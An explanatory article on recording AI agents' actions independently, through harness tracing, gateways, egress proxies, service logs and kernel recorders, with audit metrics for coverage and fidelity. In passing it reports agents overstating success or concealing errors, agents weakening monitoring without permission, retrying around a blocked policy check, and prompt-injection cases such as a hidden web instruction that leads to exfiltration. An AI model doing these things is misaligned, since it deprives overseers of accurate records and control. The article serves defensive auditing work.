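# Independent Logging of AI Agent Actions: Gateways, Audit Trails and What They Can Prove

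## How an agent's action reaches the world, and who can record it

Independent logging of AI agent actions means having an outside party keep the record of what an AI agent does, instead of leaving that record to the agent or to the organisation that runs it. Accountants, stock exchanges and hospitals have long kept audit trails, which are ordered records that let somebody else check later what happened. On ordinary computer systems, the program that writes the trail runs with privileges that normal users lack, so they cannot stop the program or edit the trail. Many AI agents lack this separation because the same software does the work and writes the log.

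An agent here is an AI model run in a loop that lets it take actions through tools, such as running a command, querying a database or sending a message. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same definition, taken from the programmer Simon Willison. The organisation that deploys and runs the agent is its operator. The operator is often a different company from the developer that trained the model, so it may have full control of a log that the developer cannot reach.

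### One tool call from start to finish

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a company's agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it. The next day the recipient complains that the email disclosed information it should not have. This section follows one step of that job, the lookup of a customer's record.

The lookup begins as text, because a model cannot open a database itself. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model only emits a structured request, known as a tool call, and other code carries it out. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) shows a tool call from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It contains the tool's name, the command to run, the folder to run it in and an identifier. The result comes back with the same identifier, so an auditor can match the two. When the model emits the request,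 the company serving the model can record it, but the company can also alter its own copy.

Next the request reaches the harness, the software that runs the agent, passes on its tool calls and usually writes its log. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) defines the harness as all the code that runs between one call to the model and the next, including the code that shortens the conversation history and manages the agent's memory, and identifies it as the place where audit evidence is created or lost. The harness may run the call, ask a person to approve it, or refuse it. In most agents of the kind that Pirch and colleagues studied, this log is a plain file without the protection that an operating system gives its own logs. The operator can edit the file, and quite possibly the agent's tools can too.

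An agent's traffic may pass through a gateway, a proxy between the harness and everything else that can record the traffic and sometimes block it. The gateway can sit between the harness and the model. Codex, for example, sends its model requests to an address that the user can configure, which can point to any server with the same interface. The gateway can also sit between the harness and the tools, where the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard. In Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, whoever owns the data or the tool runs an MCP server, and the AI application that connects to it is an MCP client.

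The current version of the standard, which Model Context Protocol (2026) released on 28 July, requires requests sent over HTTP to carry the method and the tool's name in their headers, the short labels that come before the body of a message. A gateway can then route or refuse a call without reading the body. In the release notes' example, a search for otters, the headers give the method and the tool, "search", and only the body mentions otters. A gateway that keeps only headers would therefore record that the agent looked up a customer, but not which one. The release also removed the session identifier, so each request is now independent. Anyone who wants to group the calls of one job has to find the link elsewhere, for instance in a handle that the tool issues and the model passes back as an argument, which is also in the body.

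If the call is a command on the agent's own machine, the operating system then executes it, and a recorder in the kernel (the system's privileged core) can note which files changed and which connections opened. Pirch and colleagues built such a recorder for their tests because they had to catch each effect before the agent's later actions could undo it. If the customer database belongs to a remote service, the service runs the query and can keep its own log, which the operator cannot edit. These records are the closest to the event. The database's log, unlike a harness log, is evidence that the query ran and not just that a request went out.

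The model provider, rather than the operator, executes some actions. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and page fetching, on its own servers, and a single request from the operator's software can trigger several searches before a reply arrives. The reply lists the tool calls and their results. A gateway in front of the model therefore captures the provider's report of the action, while a recorder on the operator's machine captures little more than a connection to Anthropic.

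Finally, the harness formats the result, appends it to the conversation and sends the conversation to the model again. Codex resends the whole history each time, with the old prompt as an exact prefix of the new one. Anyone recording the traffic between the harness and the model can therefore compare earlier tool results with their stored copies, and a mismatch means that a result was changed between requests. This comparison is no longer possible once a conversation grows too long, because Codex then replaces the history with a shorter, partly encrypted list. The check also can't detect a result that was false from the start and that the harness repeated unchanged.

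| Step | Who can write a record | Who could change that record |
|---|---|---|
| Model emits the request | Model provider; a gateway on the line to the provider | Whoever administers the provider's servers or the gateway |
| Harness dispatches it | Harness, usually into a local file | Operator; often also the agent's tools |
| Gateway forwards it | Gateway | Whoever administers the gateway |
| Operating system or remote service executes it | Kernel recorder; the service's own log | Administrator of the machine; owner of the service |
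| Result returns | Harness, gateway and provider, each for itself | Each of them, for its own copy |

An independent record is one written by a party that neither the audited agent nor its operator controls. An operator that runs the harness, the gateway, the machine and the database has many logs, but it controls nearly all of them. Of the places in the table, the provider's servers, a remote service and a gateway run by an outside party could supply an independent record. The provider's servers no longer qualify when the conduct of its own model is in dispute.

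### Recording, monitoring and blocking

Recording means writing down what happened. Monitoring means judging that record, while the agent runs or afterwards. Blocking means stopping an action before it takes effect. One product can do all three, but doing one well doesn't mean it does the others well.

A component that blocks an agent's actions also has to record what it blocked, as the email case shows. Suppose, as Nian and colleagues do, that the agent first tried to send a different email and a policy check blocked it, so the agent changed the content, tried again and got a person's approval. The block worked, but if the record holds only the lookup and the email that was sent, an auditor can't tell a run with no blocked attempts from one in which the agent got around the policy by retrying.

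Monitoring can't check what the log leaves out. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an attempt to replay existing agent logs through an automatic rule-checker. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so rules about the order of actions were reduced to flagging risky types of action. Even a decent log still has to be interpreted. On Who&When, a benchmark of failure logs from multi-agent systems, the best of three early methods identified the step responsible for the failure in 14.2% of cases, a figure that *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also reports. Later methods may well do better.

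Blocking has the strictest requirements for position, because the blocker must sit in the action's path and decide before the action happens. The delay can be small. Nian and colleagues measured a median of 8.3 milliseconds for checking each action in advance and writing a tamper-evident record of it. Covering every action is harder. For example, the sandbox that confines Codex applies only to its built-in shell tool, so tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that review after the fact is not enough for delegated work, and that the evidence has to reach someone with the authority to intervene while the action can still be changed. Once an email has gone out, the record can only help to explain or limit the damage.

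### What "no model access" means

Much of the interest in outside logging comes from the hope that a firm could do it without the developer's cooperation and without access to the model. Model access here means access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produced), internal activations (the values it computes while running), training, or unpublished reasoning. It does not include seeing the traffic that enters and leaves the model.

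The literature on audits classifies access differently, and its terms are inconsistent. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) uses "grey-box" for a partial view of a model's inner workings, such as activations or sampling probabilities. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, use it for an investigator who has prompts, logs and tool-call traces but no weights. A firm with a full set of agent logs and no view of the model's inner workings could therefore have grey-box access under the later definition but not the earlier one. It is safer to classify each item separately, counting it as traffic if an ordinary paying customer of the model would send or receive it.

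A gateway that reads prompts and replies in clear text holds the operator's instructions to the model, the list of tools, and every call and result sent over that connection. Holding this much data is a serious privacy matter, but the provider and customer exchange all of it anyway, so the firm running the gateway has no model access. The same is true of sampling probabilities when a provider includes them in its replies.

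A firm that only records an agent's actions has less access than a black-box auditor in one respect, because it cannot query the system. Black-box access lets an auditor design inputs, query the system and study the outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls it the weakest form of access to a trained model and the minimum that auditors should get. But the recording firm has a record of the run that actually took place. Later queries may not reproduce that run, because models sample their outputs partly at random and, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out, providers can update them silently.

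Reasoning summaries are harder to classify. Codex receives a short, readable summary of the model's reasoning and an encrypted block that only OpenAI's servers can decrypt. A gateway can store both. The summary is traffic, and a recorder may use it with the same caution as any other summary. The encrypted block contains unpublished reasoning that nobody at the gateway can read, so storing it doesn't give the recorder model access either, though obtaining the key would.

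At the other extreme is a recorder that captures only which network addresses a machine connected to and when. It has no access to the model, doesn't capture tool calls, arguments or replies, and may be unable to tell the agent's connections from those of other software on the machine. Still, its records can contradict a claim that the agent never contacted a certain server.

The main thing an outside observer can't determine is why an agent acted. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial adviser's agent that steers clients towards a fraudulent product and finally triggers an unauthorised transaction. The firm that deployed it can compare logs, prompts and tool traces, and may find a corrupted document that the agent had read. But if the fault lies in poisoned training data, only the model's provider has the evidence to test for it. An outside log could establish which transaction went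 through and what the model received beforehand, but not why the model acted on it.

### Why the agent's own account is weak evidence

The simplest way to find out what an agent did is to ask it, but its answer may be wrong. Codex, for example, ends every turn with a message to the user, which might say that it has added a requested file. It produces that message separately from the file, and nothing in its loop ensures that the message is accurate.

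*Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026) applies the distinction to an automated money transfer. An investigator can use the tool log to establish which account number the agent submitted and what the payment tool returned, but can use the agent's explanation to establish only what the agent said, even if the explanation is true. If nothing in the preserved evidence ties the agent's citation to a particular document, an investigator who names the right document has only guessed correctly, and the guess won't survive a challenge in court.

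Agents also occasionally misreport their work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* evaluated 8,600 transcripts of real coding sessions from the public SWE-chat dataset and internal traffic. In 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions, the agent severely oversold its success, for example by declaring unfinished work done or concealing errors that were still occurring. In 1.9%, it severely weakened monitoring or review without the user's permission. Most closing messages are probably accurate enough for everyday use, but auditors tend to examine sessions because something has gone wrong, so the sessions they see are not a random sample.

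A log written by the harness is better evidence than the agent's own account, but only if neither the agent nor anyone who can influence it can access the file. Pirch and colleagues tested four popular open-source agents and found that an outsider with no direct access to the machine could tamper with the log files of three of them. Anyone who doubts the agent therefore has some reason to doubt its log too, and to look for records made at a gateway, in the operating system, or at the service that carried out the request. Can such records reveal an incident that the operator missed or would rather not report? Can they support AI control, meaning measures that limit the harm an AI system can do even if it is not trustworthy, when the agent may be trying to keep its actions out of the record?

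## Where a recorder can sit and what it sees there

Suppose an employee asks a coding agent to back up a table of customer records every night. The agent writes a script, adds an entry to the machine's scheduler (the program that starts jobs at set times), reports that it has finished, and exits. At two the next morning the scheduler runs the script, which uploads the table to a cloud storage folder that anyone on the internet can read.

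An investigator now has to find out what left the company, where it went, and which exchange with the model led to it. A recorder could have been running in the harness, in a gateway, at the edge of the network, at the storage service or in the operating system's kernel. In several of these places, even a recorder that worked perfectly would have no trace of the upload.

### Tracing code inside the harness

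The harness handles tool calls in readable form, so code inside it can make a detailed record with little effort. Much of this code follows OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. Its basic unit is the span, which records one operation's name, start and end times, and attributes, along with the identifier of the operation that started it. Spans with the same trace identifier form a tree.

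Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can build such a tree for each prompt, as Anthropic's *Monitoring* describes. An interaction span covers the whole turn. Beneath it are spans for each request to the model and each tool call, and every tool call has one child span for the wait for permission and another for the execution. When the agent starts a subagent, the subagent's spans go under the tool call that started it. The backup job would produce roughly this tree:

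```
interaction (the employee's request)
├── request to the model
├── tool call: write the script
│   ├── wait for permission
│   └── execution
├── request to the model
├── tool call: add the scheduler entry
│   ├── wait for permission
│   └── execution
└── request to the model (closing message)
```

Claude Code also exports a separate event showing whether each tool call was allowed or denied. An auditor with these events could spot the blocked first attempt that was missing from the record in the email example.

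The tree contains much less with the default settings. Tracing is off until the operator turns it on and names a collector, the server that receives the spans. Even then, the spans leave out prompt text, tool input details and the content that tools return. Recent versions add the name of the first program in a shell command if it is on a fixed list, so a default trace can show that the agent ran git but not what it used git to do. For the backup job, a default trace would show that the agent used a file tool and ran a shell command, but not the script's name or text.

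These defaults follow the standard, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which makes a tool call's arguments and result optional. It advises against capturing instructions, user messages and model outputs by default because they are sensitive and often large. It suggests that production systems store this content separately, with its own access controls, and put only a reference in the span. It also allows a hook inside the program to change the content before the span records it, for example to remove personal data, so an auditor can't assume that a span holds a verbatim copy.

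The standard is also unfinished. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, which defines the spans for creating and invoking agents, still has the status "Development". Greptime (2026), a database vendor, reported in May that there was no public timetable for a stable version and that field names might still change. An auditor comparing this year's traces with next year's may have to translate between versions.

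Some spans never reach the collector. Claude Code sends them in batches, every five seconds by default, and any unsent spans are lost if the process is killed. Anthropic also warns that export errors are silent by default. If the collector is unreachable, the agent keeps running and drops the telemetry. A gap in the trace could therefore mean that the agent was idle, the agent crashed or the network failed.

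A company's administrators can fix the collector's address in settings that override a developer's own, but a developer can still switch off a whole category of telemetry unless the administrators lock that setting too. When one application serves many customers, Claude Code's identity fields describe the application's credential, so the application has to add the name of the customer the agent acted for.

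The harness can't trace work that it doesn't start. Application code often runs tools directly, and OpenTelemetry's guidance is for developers to add spans by hand for any calls that automatic instrumentation misses. A shell command gets one execution span, however many programs it launches. Claude Code passes the trace identifier to shell commands, so a program that writes its own spans can add them to the same trace, but most ordinary scripts write none. The scheduler starts the backup script hours later, so the harness records nothing about the upload.

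### Gateways in front of the model

An agent needs no added code to use a model gateway, only a new address for its model requests. Snowflake, a data-platform company, has a gateway in public preview. Claude Code can be connected to it by setting three environment variables, and Snowflake's command-line tool can set them when it launches the agent.

A gateway that logs full content records the backup script and the scheduler entry as the model wrote them, because both pass through it as tool-call arguments in the model's replies. But its only evidence that the script reached the disk is the harness's report.

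How much of this a gateway keeps varies from product to product:

- Cloudflare's *Logging* lists the prompt, response, provider, time, status, token usage, cost, duration and client software among the things an entry can include. Its gateway stores prompts and responses by default.
- Snowflake has one switch for how a call behaved (model, tokens, delay, status) and a separate one for prompts and replies, which customers have to turn on.
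- Kong's *AI Gateway audit log reference* describes logs with detailed information about request and response payloads.
- ngrok logs the caller's address, the method, path and status of the request, and the size of the response, but no information specific to AI.

An operator that has "gateway logs" may thus hold the complete script or only the fact that some request succeeded at 16:04.

The caller may also be able to limit what the log keeps. With Cloudflare's gateway, a request can include a header that prevents the gateway from storing an entry for it. Another header, which Cloudflare's *Log AI Gateway request metadata without storing payloads* (2026) announced in March, keeps the entry but drops the prompt and response. Both headers are sensible for privacy but awkward in an audit, because the software under audit can control what the log retains for each request. According to Cloudflare,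 the headers do not affect what its separate export service, Logpush, sends, so that export is the safer basis for an audit trail.

A model gateway misses any traffic that a program sends directly to the provider's address. Snowflake's advertised claim that no client opts out holds only for clients that somebody has pointed at the gateway. Before it had the gateway, Snowflake compared its telemetry with its providers' bills for the first time and found nearly 50% "dark spend", meaning AI costs that it couldn't tie to an engineer. That figure doesn't measure how much a gateway misses, but the comparison is a good check because the provider counts the usage independently of the operator. An operator can also narrow the gap by keeping the provider's credentials only in the gateway and blocking direct connections.

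### Gateways in front of the tools

To install an MCP gateway, the operator gives the harness the gateway's address in place of the addresses of the MCP servers.

Zuplo's API gateway records each MCP message twice, according to the company's *Logging and OpenTelemetry*. One span describes the message as it arrived from the client, with the method, the tool's name and the client's network address. A child span describes the message as the gateway forwarded it, with the address of the server behind the gateway. If the call fails, the span includes the type of error. An auditor can therefore tell whether a call reached the tool server or stopped at the gateway, which a log from the harness alone may not show.

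By design, Zuplo's log entries never contain customers' request bodies, access tokens, client secrets or authorisation codes. The company argues that a wider log would defeat its audit guarantees, and it has a point, since a log full of working credentials would be worth stealing. A setting that is off by default lets operators add the arguments and results of tool calls to the spans, but not to the log entries. Without it, when a call deletes a customer's record, Zuplo records the tool's name and the time, but not which customer. Snowflake's gateway, which also handles MCP traffic, records the identity behind each tool call and whether the call was completed, failed or was denied by policy.

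Model Context Protocol (MCP) messages can also carry the trace identifier. The protocol's documentation gives the field names and formats, so that spans from the client, the gateway and the tool server can be joined into one tree. The July version of the protocol dropped session identifiers, so this is one of the few standard ways left to group the calls of one job.

However, adding one recorder can break the link to another. By default, Claude Code sends its trace identifier to the model provider and to MCP servers over HTTP only if it connects directly to Anthropic's service, because some proxies reject headers they don't recognise. If an operator adds a model gateway, the identifier also stops reaching the MCP servers and shell commands unless the operator changes another setting. Both gateways would still work as intended, but the identifier would no longer link their records.

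An MCP gateway would probably record nothing of the backup job. Coding agents usually write files and run commands with built-in tools, and the script uploads the table with an ordinary command-line program. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, notes that agents with a shell can call its services directly and bypass MCP servers entirely. It recommends that developers build agents to go through MCP servers where possible, partly because this makes monitoring easier. An operator that wants to rely on an MCP gateway's record has to remove the agent's shell access or monitor it by other means.

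### Proxies at the edge of the network

An egress proxy handles connections that leave a machine or a company network. The operator installs it in the network and sets the firewall to block other routes out, so it doesn't depend on the agent's configuration. It covers programs the agent wrote as well as programs unrelated to AI. Of the recorders described so far, only the egress proxy would record anything about the upload.

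For an ordinary encrypted connection, a proxy can usually record the destination's name, the time and the amount of data sent in each direction. To record more, it has to decrypt the traffic, which requires installing a special certificate on each machine so that programs accept the proxy in place of the real destination. It can then record the method, path and status of each request, much as ngrok's gateway does, and the content as well if the operator wants it.

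For the backup job, a proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic would show that the machine connected to the storage provider at 2 a.m. and sent, say, 40 megabytes. That is good evidence that data left the machine, but a company that uses the same provider for everything may have hundreds of similar connections each night.

Actions that stay on the machine, such as writing the script and scheduling it, never reach the proxy. Some programs reject the proxy's certificate, so administrators exempt them, and the proxy passes their traffic along without reading its content. Many coding agents run on developers' own machines, and a laptop on a home network may not send its traffic through the proxy at all.

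### Logs kept by the service that the agent acts on

The storage service that received the upload can log it without any software on the operator's side. AWS calls this log CloudTrail. Each entry includes the action, the time, the credential used, the network address the request came from and the request's parameters.

CloudTrail's default settings would not record the upload. AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events* lists four types of event, and only management events are logged by default. These cover creating, changing and deleting resources such as storage folders. Reading or writing a single file inside a folder is a data event. AWS's *Logging data events* explains that customers have to turn on logging for data events and pay extra for it, and that they can limit it to particular folders or actions. AWS's *WKLD.07*, a security guideline, recommends turning it on for any storage that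 holds sensitive data.

AWS writes the CloudTrail entries, but the customer decides which events it records. If a company never turned on data events, CloudTrail has no entry for the leaked table, even if nobody deleted one.

Agents that go through AWS's own MCP server leave a much fuller record. AWS's example entry includes an exact copy of the request's parameters, the response, a session identifier and the execution time in milliseconds. Anyone matching these entries with a harness log has to allow for small differences, because CloudTrail drops the prefix the client puts before a tool's name and its log files are in no particular order. The example is marked as a data event, so an operator should check that CloudTrail is set to keep such events.

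A service's log shows which credential was used for a call, and an agent often uses its user's credential. A developer's coding agent typically uses whatever AWS credentials are on the developer's machine, so CloudTrail records the agent's calls under the developer's identity. AWS partly solves this by having the MCP servers it runs add a marker, which the caller can't forge, to every call they make to other AWS services. An operator who runs the MCP server has to write the code that adds a label, and everyone else has to trust that nobody has modified that code. A call from a shell has no such marker. With data events on, CloudTrail would record the backup upload as an ordinary write by the employee or the machine, with no sign that an agent wrote the script.

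The service's log shows that the table arrived, and the gateway's log can show what the model wrote. The missing steps all took place on one machine, where a file appeared, a scheduler opened it, a process started and a connection went out.

### Recorders in the operating system

Programs must make system calls to the kernel to open files, start other programs or use the network. A recorder in the kernel can log these calls whichever program makes them.

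On Linux, such recorders usually use eBPF, which lets an administrator load small programs into the running kernel. The kernel first checks that each program will finish and will access only memory it is allowed to use. An eBPF program can attach to an event, such as the start of a process, and copy out details each time the event occurs. It can also attach to a function in an ordinary program or library. Neither the kernel nor the agent needs any changes, but whoever installs the recorder needs administrator rights on the machine.

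Security teams already use general recorders of this kind, such as Falco and Tracee. Their logs are thorough but hard to interpret. They may show that a shell wrote to a file and changed the schedule, but not the request behind it, which a reader needs to tell a normal backup from a break-in. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) adds the request by recording the agent's conversation with the model on the same machine.

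The conversation is encrypted on the network, but not inside the agent. A program typically hands outgoing text to a library such as OpenSSL to be encrypted, and gets incoming messages back from the library decrypted. AgentSight attaches to the two library functions that do this and copies the readable text. It needs no proxy, no certificate and no change to the agent's settings. Other eBPF programs record which processes start, which files they open and which connections they make. A filter in the kernel keeps the volume down by passing on only the events of the agent's process and its descendants.

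AgentSight then has to work out which system calls came from which reply. It uses three signals:

- **Process tree.** The process that made the call descends from the agent.
- **Timing.** The call came shortly after a reply from the model, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Arguments.** A file name, web address or command in the reply also appears in the system call.

In the backup example, the model's reply contains a tool call to write a file with a certain name. A fraction of a second later, a process under the agent opens a file of that name for writing, and AgentSight joins the tool call and the file opening into one trace. It then gives the trace to a second AI model, which checks for behaviour that doesn't fit the task.

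Zheng and colleagues timed Claude Code on three tasks, running each three times with the recorder and three times without. With the recorder, it took 3.4% longer (4.35 seconds) to study a code repository, 4.9% longer (1.10 seconds) to write code and 0.4% longer (0.32 seconds) to compile a project, an average of 2.9%. The individual percentages are rough because there were only three runs each and the model's replies vary, but the slowdown is evidently small.

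The evidence that AgentSight catches problems is weaker and comes from three case studies. In the first, a hidden instruction on a web page led an agent to send out a system file. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, which its second model classified as an attack with high confidence. In the second, AgentSight detected an agent that kept repeating a failing search. In the third, it monitored six coding agents and showed that they sometimes waited for one another's files. These cases show that the method can work, but they don't measure how often it misses attacks or raises false alarms.

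Zheng and colleagues overstate AgentSight's reliability when they call its recording points tamper-proof and say that no system action goes unobserved there. The recorder has to attach to the encryption library that the agent uses, and somebody has to adapt it before it can capture text from software with a different library. Anyone with administrator rights can remove the recorder, including the operator and any agent that runs with those rights. The filter that keeps the volume manageable discards everything outside the agent's process tree.

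The backup script is outside that tree because it is launched by the scheduler, which was running before the agent started. Even without the filter, the upload would fall outside the half-second window, because it comes hours after the model's reply.

### Tracing an effect after the agent has exited

*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case. Like AgentSight, it uses eBPF and reads the conversation at the encryption library. AgentSight compares events afterwards, but AgentLoupe attaches a number to whatever the agent touches, and the number stays there when the agent exits.

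For the backup job it would work as follows, with 41 as an example:

1. The harness sends the employee's request to the model. AgentLoupe recognises it as a new prompt from keywords near the start of the message, and gives the thread that sent it the label 41.
2. The agent starts a shell. A child process inherits its parent's label, so the shell is now 41 too.
3. The shell writes the script and the scheduler entry. When a labelled process writes to a file, the kernel's entry for that file gets the label.
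4. The agent exits. The two files are still 41.
5. At two in the morning the scheduler opens the entry and takes on its label. It runs the script, and the new process gets 41 from the script's file.
6. The process connects to the storage service, and the connection gets the label as well.

Every record that AgentLoupe writes includes the label, so an investigator who starts from the strange connection can look up label 41 and find the script, the scheduler entry and the original request. Researchers had spread labels through operating systems in this way long before AI agents. Bao and colleagues point out that those earlier systems could trace the files back to the agent's process but no further, because they could not read the encrypted request to the model.

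These labels tend to spread too far. If every process that reads a labelled file becomes labelled, and every file it then writes does too, much of the machine will soon be labelled 41 and the label will be useless. AgentLoupe has several rules to limit this. Labels move only at specific handovers, such as starting a process, writing or opening a file, running it, or sending and receiving data. A new prompt gets a new number, with a reference to the old one if the two are connected. An older label can't replace a newer one, and a label from one session can't take over another session, although AgentLoupe still records the refused transfer so that an investigator can follow it. Users can also exclude noisy files or let labels expire, but if labels last a week, a job that runs once a month can't be traced.

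AgentLoupe keeps the labels in tables in the kernel's memory, not in the files. They would presumably disappear when the machine restarts unless the recorder saved and restored them, and a script copied to another machine would arrive without its label. AgentLoupe also copies at most about 128 kilobytes of each encrypted record, so a long message may be incomplete, though the system flags the loss.

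Bao and colleagues measured how much recording slowed Claude Code on three tasks, averaging five runs of each. They also tested AgentSight, and AgentLoupe with label spreading turned off, on the same tasks. The table shows the extra time compared with no recorder. It also includes AgentSight's original results, which come from a different machine, an older version of Claude Code and different projects.

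| Task | AgentSight, original test by Zheng and colleagues | AgentSight, later test by Bao and colleagues | AgentLoupe, labels not spreading | AgentLoupe, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studying a repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| Compiling | 0.4% | 1.7% | −0.1% | 7.7% |

Most of AgentLoupe's overhead comes from spreading the labels. This is clearest in compiling, which involves many file operations and few exchanges with the model. The −0.1% can't be a real speed-up, so differences of that size are noise. An operator would probably accept 8% overhead on a coding agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model, but might not on a busy server.

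Two case studies tested whether the labels trace actions to the correct source. In the first, an agent left behind a script and a scheduler entry, and the scheduler later ran the script, which opened a network connection. AgentLoupe made 165 log entries, covering five exchanges with the model, and tied the connection to the exchange that had produced the script. In the second, one session left an instruction in a file that coding agents read for guidance. A later session read the file and, when its user made an ordinary request, ran a command that the user hadn't asked for. AgentLoupe made 126 entries in two chains, and the file's label linked the chains.

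Both successes were staged, and Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how often a label spreads to something the agent didn't cause or fails to reach something it did. They also didn't run AgentSight on the two cases, so their claim that it would miss the links rests on its design. That argument is convincing for a job started by the scheduler.

They call the association between an action and its label definitive, which seems too generous even if labels are always passed on correctly. A label proves only that a process touched something labelled, and a process that opens one labelled file keeps the label even if it then does something unrelated. If the scheduler picked up label 41 from the backup entry and then ran somebody else's job, an investigator would have to read the files to see that the agent had nothing to do with that job. Until someone measures the error rates,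 a label is better treated as a lead than as a finding.

### What each position records of the backup job

The table applies when each recorder works as designed, the agent uses built-in tools for files and commands, and the script uploads directly to the storage service.

| Position | Agent writes and schedules the script | Scheduler runs it | Table is uploaded | Link from upload to request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
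| Tracing in the harness | Tool calls and times; text if switched on | Nothing | Nothing | None |
| Model gateway | The script's full text, if the gateway keeps content | Nothing | Nothing | None |
| MCP gateway | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | None |
| Egress proxy | Nothing | Nothing | Time, destination and size; content if it decrypts | None |
| Storage service's log | Nothing | Nothing | File, credential and time, if data events are on | None |
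| AgentSight | The exchange, the files and the commands | Nothing | Nothing | None |
| AgentLoupe | The exchange, the files and the commands | The process and its label | The connection and its label | The label |

An operator without AgentLoupe can still make a reasonable case by combining records. The gateway's copy of the script names the storage folder, the file and the hour. The storage service logs a write of that file to that folder at that hour, and the proxy records a transfer of about the right size, so few investigators would put the match down to coincidence.

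The match between the gateway's record and the storage log depends on the script staying as the model wrote it. If a colleague changed a private folder in the script to a public one, the gateway would still have the original version, and the storage log would show only where the table ended up. The investigator could see from the mismatch that something had changed, but would need a record from the machine itself to find out who changed it.

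## What a record must contain: fields, standards and law

A recorder in the right place can still write down too little. Suppose a support agent queries a customer database and this entry appears in the log:

```
14:02:07  agent=support-bot  tool=query_database  status=success
```

A log entry that records only that an agent used a customer database can be accurate and unaltered, yet it would be the same whether the agent looked up one customer's delivery address or copied every customer's bank details. An investigator looking into a leak could not tell from the entry which had happened. Nian and colleagues use a similar case to show that a log can cover an action without containing enough detail to determine what the action was.

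### Coverage and fidelity

Coverage means that an action appears in the record at all. Fidelity means that its entry has the fields somebody would need to reconstruct it. Nian and colleagues give each a metric:

```
coverage = relevant actions with at least one recorded field
           / relevant actions that took place

fidelity = average, over the recorded actions, of
           (needed fields recorded / needed fields)
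```

Suppose an agent takes four relevant actions, and reconstructing each one requires five fields: the tool, the arguments, the result, the time and the user. A log that has only the tool and the time for all four actions scores 1 for coverage and 0.4 for fidelity. A log that has all five fields for one action and nothing for the other three scores 0.25 for coverage and 1 for fidelity. Fidelity is averaged over recorded actions only, so a vendor who quotes it alone can make a log that omits most actions look perfect.

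Both numbers also depend on which actions the operator decides beforehand are relevant. An operator who leaves out shell commands can report full coverage while recording none of them. The coverage formula also divides by the number of actions that actually took place, which the log can't supply. A tester who scripted the agent's actions knows this number, but an auditor of a live system needs a second record to estimate it.

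### Five dimensions of auditability

Nian and colleagues work backward from the verdict an auditor wants to reach to the evidence needed to support it. A complete verdict includes the action, its context, whether it complied with a stated policy, who was responsible, and what protects the record. Each part corresponds to one dimension of their framework.

| Dimension | What the auditor has to establish | Main metrics |
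|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened | Coverage and fidelity, as above |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context it happened, including retries, blocks, approvals and handovers | Share of phases observed; amount of activity in the unobserved phases |
| Policy checkability | Whether the action complied | Share of policies that the record can decide; delay between a violation and its detection |
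| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible | Share of actions with a complete chain of responsibility; average length of the recovered chain |
| Evidence integrity | Whether the record is trustworthy | Strength on a four-step scale (none, append-only, hash-chained, signed); time needed to verify it |

Lifecycle coverage has two metrics because the percentage of phases logged doesn't show how many steps are missing. A log that misses one phase in ten might lack a single step or a thousand. Neither metric distinguishes a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded. If a log contains no approval, the agent may have skipped it, or the approval tool may not write to that log. Nian and colleagues suggest explicit markers for entering and leaving each phase, but they treat the problem as open.

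They define a run as auditable if its scores reach thresholds that the operator sets for each dimension. They give no guidance on where to set the thresholds and haven't yet scored a deployed system on all five dimensions, so for now the framework works better as a checklist than as a pass mark. It is a good checklist because a log can do well on four dimensions and fail on the fifth. Some failures are also permanent. Signing a log today protects it from today onwards but can't show that nobody edited it last week, and no later analysis can restore a field that left no trace anywhere.

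### How one missing field can block a verdict

The framework covers only structural policies, meaning rules that a program can check, such as "this tool requires prior user approval". Checking a record against such a rule can show that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that the record is insufficient to tell.

Nian and colleagues prove that a policy is undecidable if a field it requires is missing from the log entries of every step that could help to decide it. For an approval rule, those steps include the approvals as well as the actions. The proof is that a verdict needs each required field to be recovered from at least one of those entries.

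Logging more entries doesn't make up for a missing field. For example, an email log that omits recipients can't be used to check a rule about recipients, even if it contains ten million emails.

The proposition is a little stricter than many real rules, because it assumes that a verdict always requires every field. For example, a rule might require a person to approve every external email. If the log shows that a person approved all of the agent's emails, the agent complied, even if the log doesn't record the recipients. The missing recipients matter only for emails that nobody approved, or if an approval is valid for one recipient and not another.

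Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, uses records constructed for teaching to work through a rule that ties approval to the recipient. A law firm's agent summarises documents and emails them. Under the firm's policy, each external email with an attachment must be covered by a grant, a permission that the firm's authorization server issues and logs. The grant must specify the recipient and a fingerprint of the attachment, and a signed-in person must approve it before the email goes out. For one email, the server logged the approval at 10:02:11 and the mail gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15. The recipient and fingerprint match across the server, gateway and agent logs, so this email complied.

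If a person approved an email to the firm's outside lawyer and none of the three logs recorded the recipient, the logs would be identical whether the agent sent the email to the lawyer or sent the attachment to a newspaper. Even the fingerprint and the four-second gap would match. A program that checks only these logs would have to give the same answer in both cases, so "complied" would be wrong in the second and "violated" would be wrong in the first. Zhao proves more generally that if a policy requires a person to approve certain values, and the independent records omit one of them, no reliable rule can conclude from those records that the agent complied.

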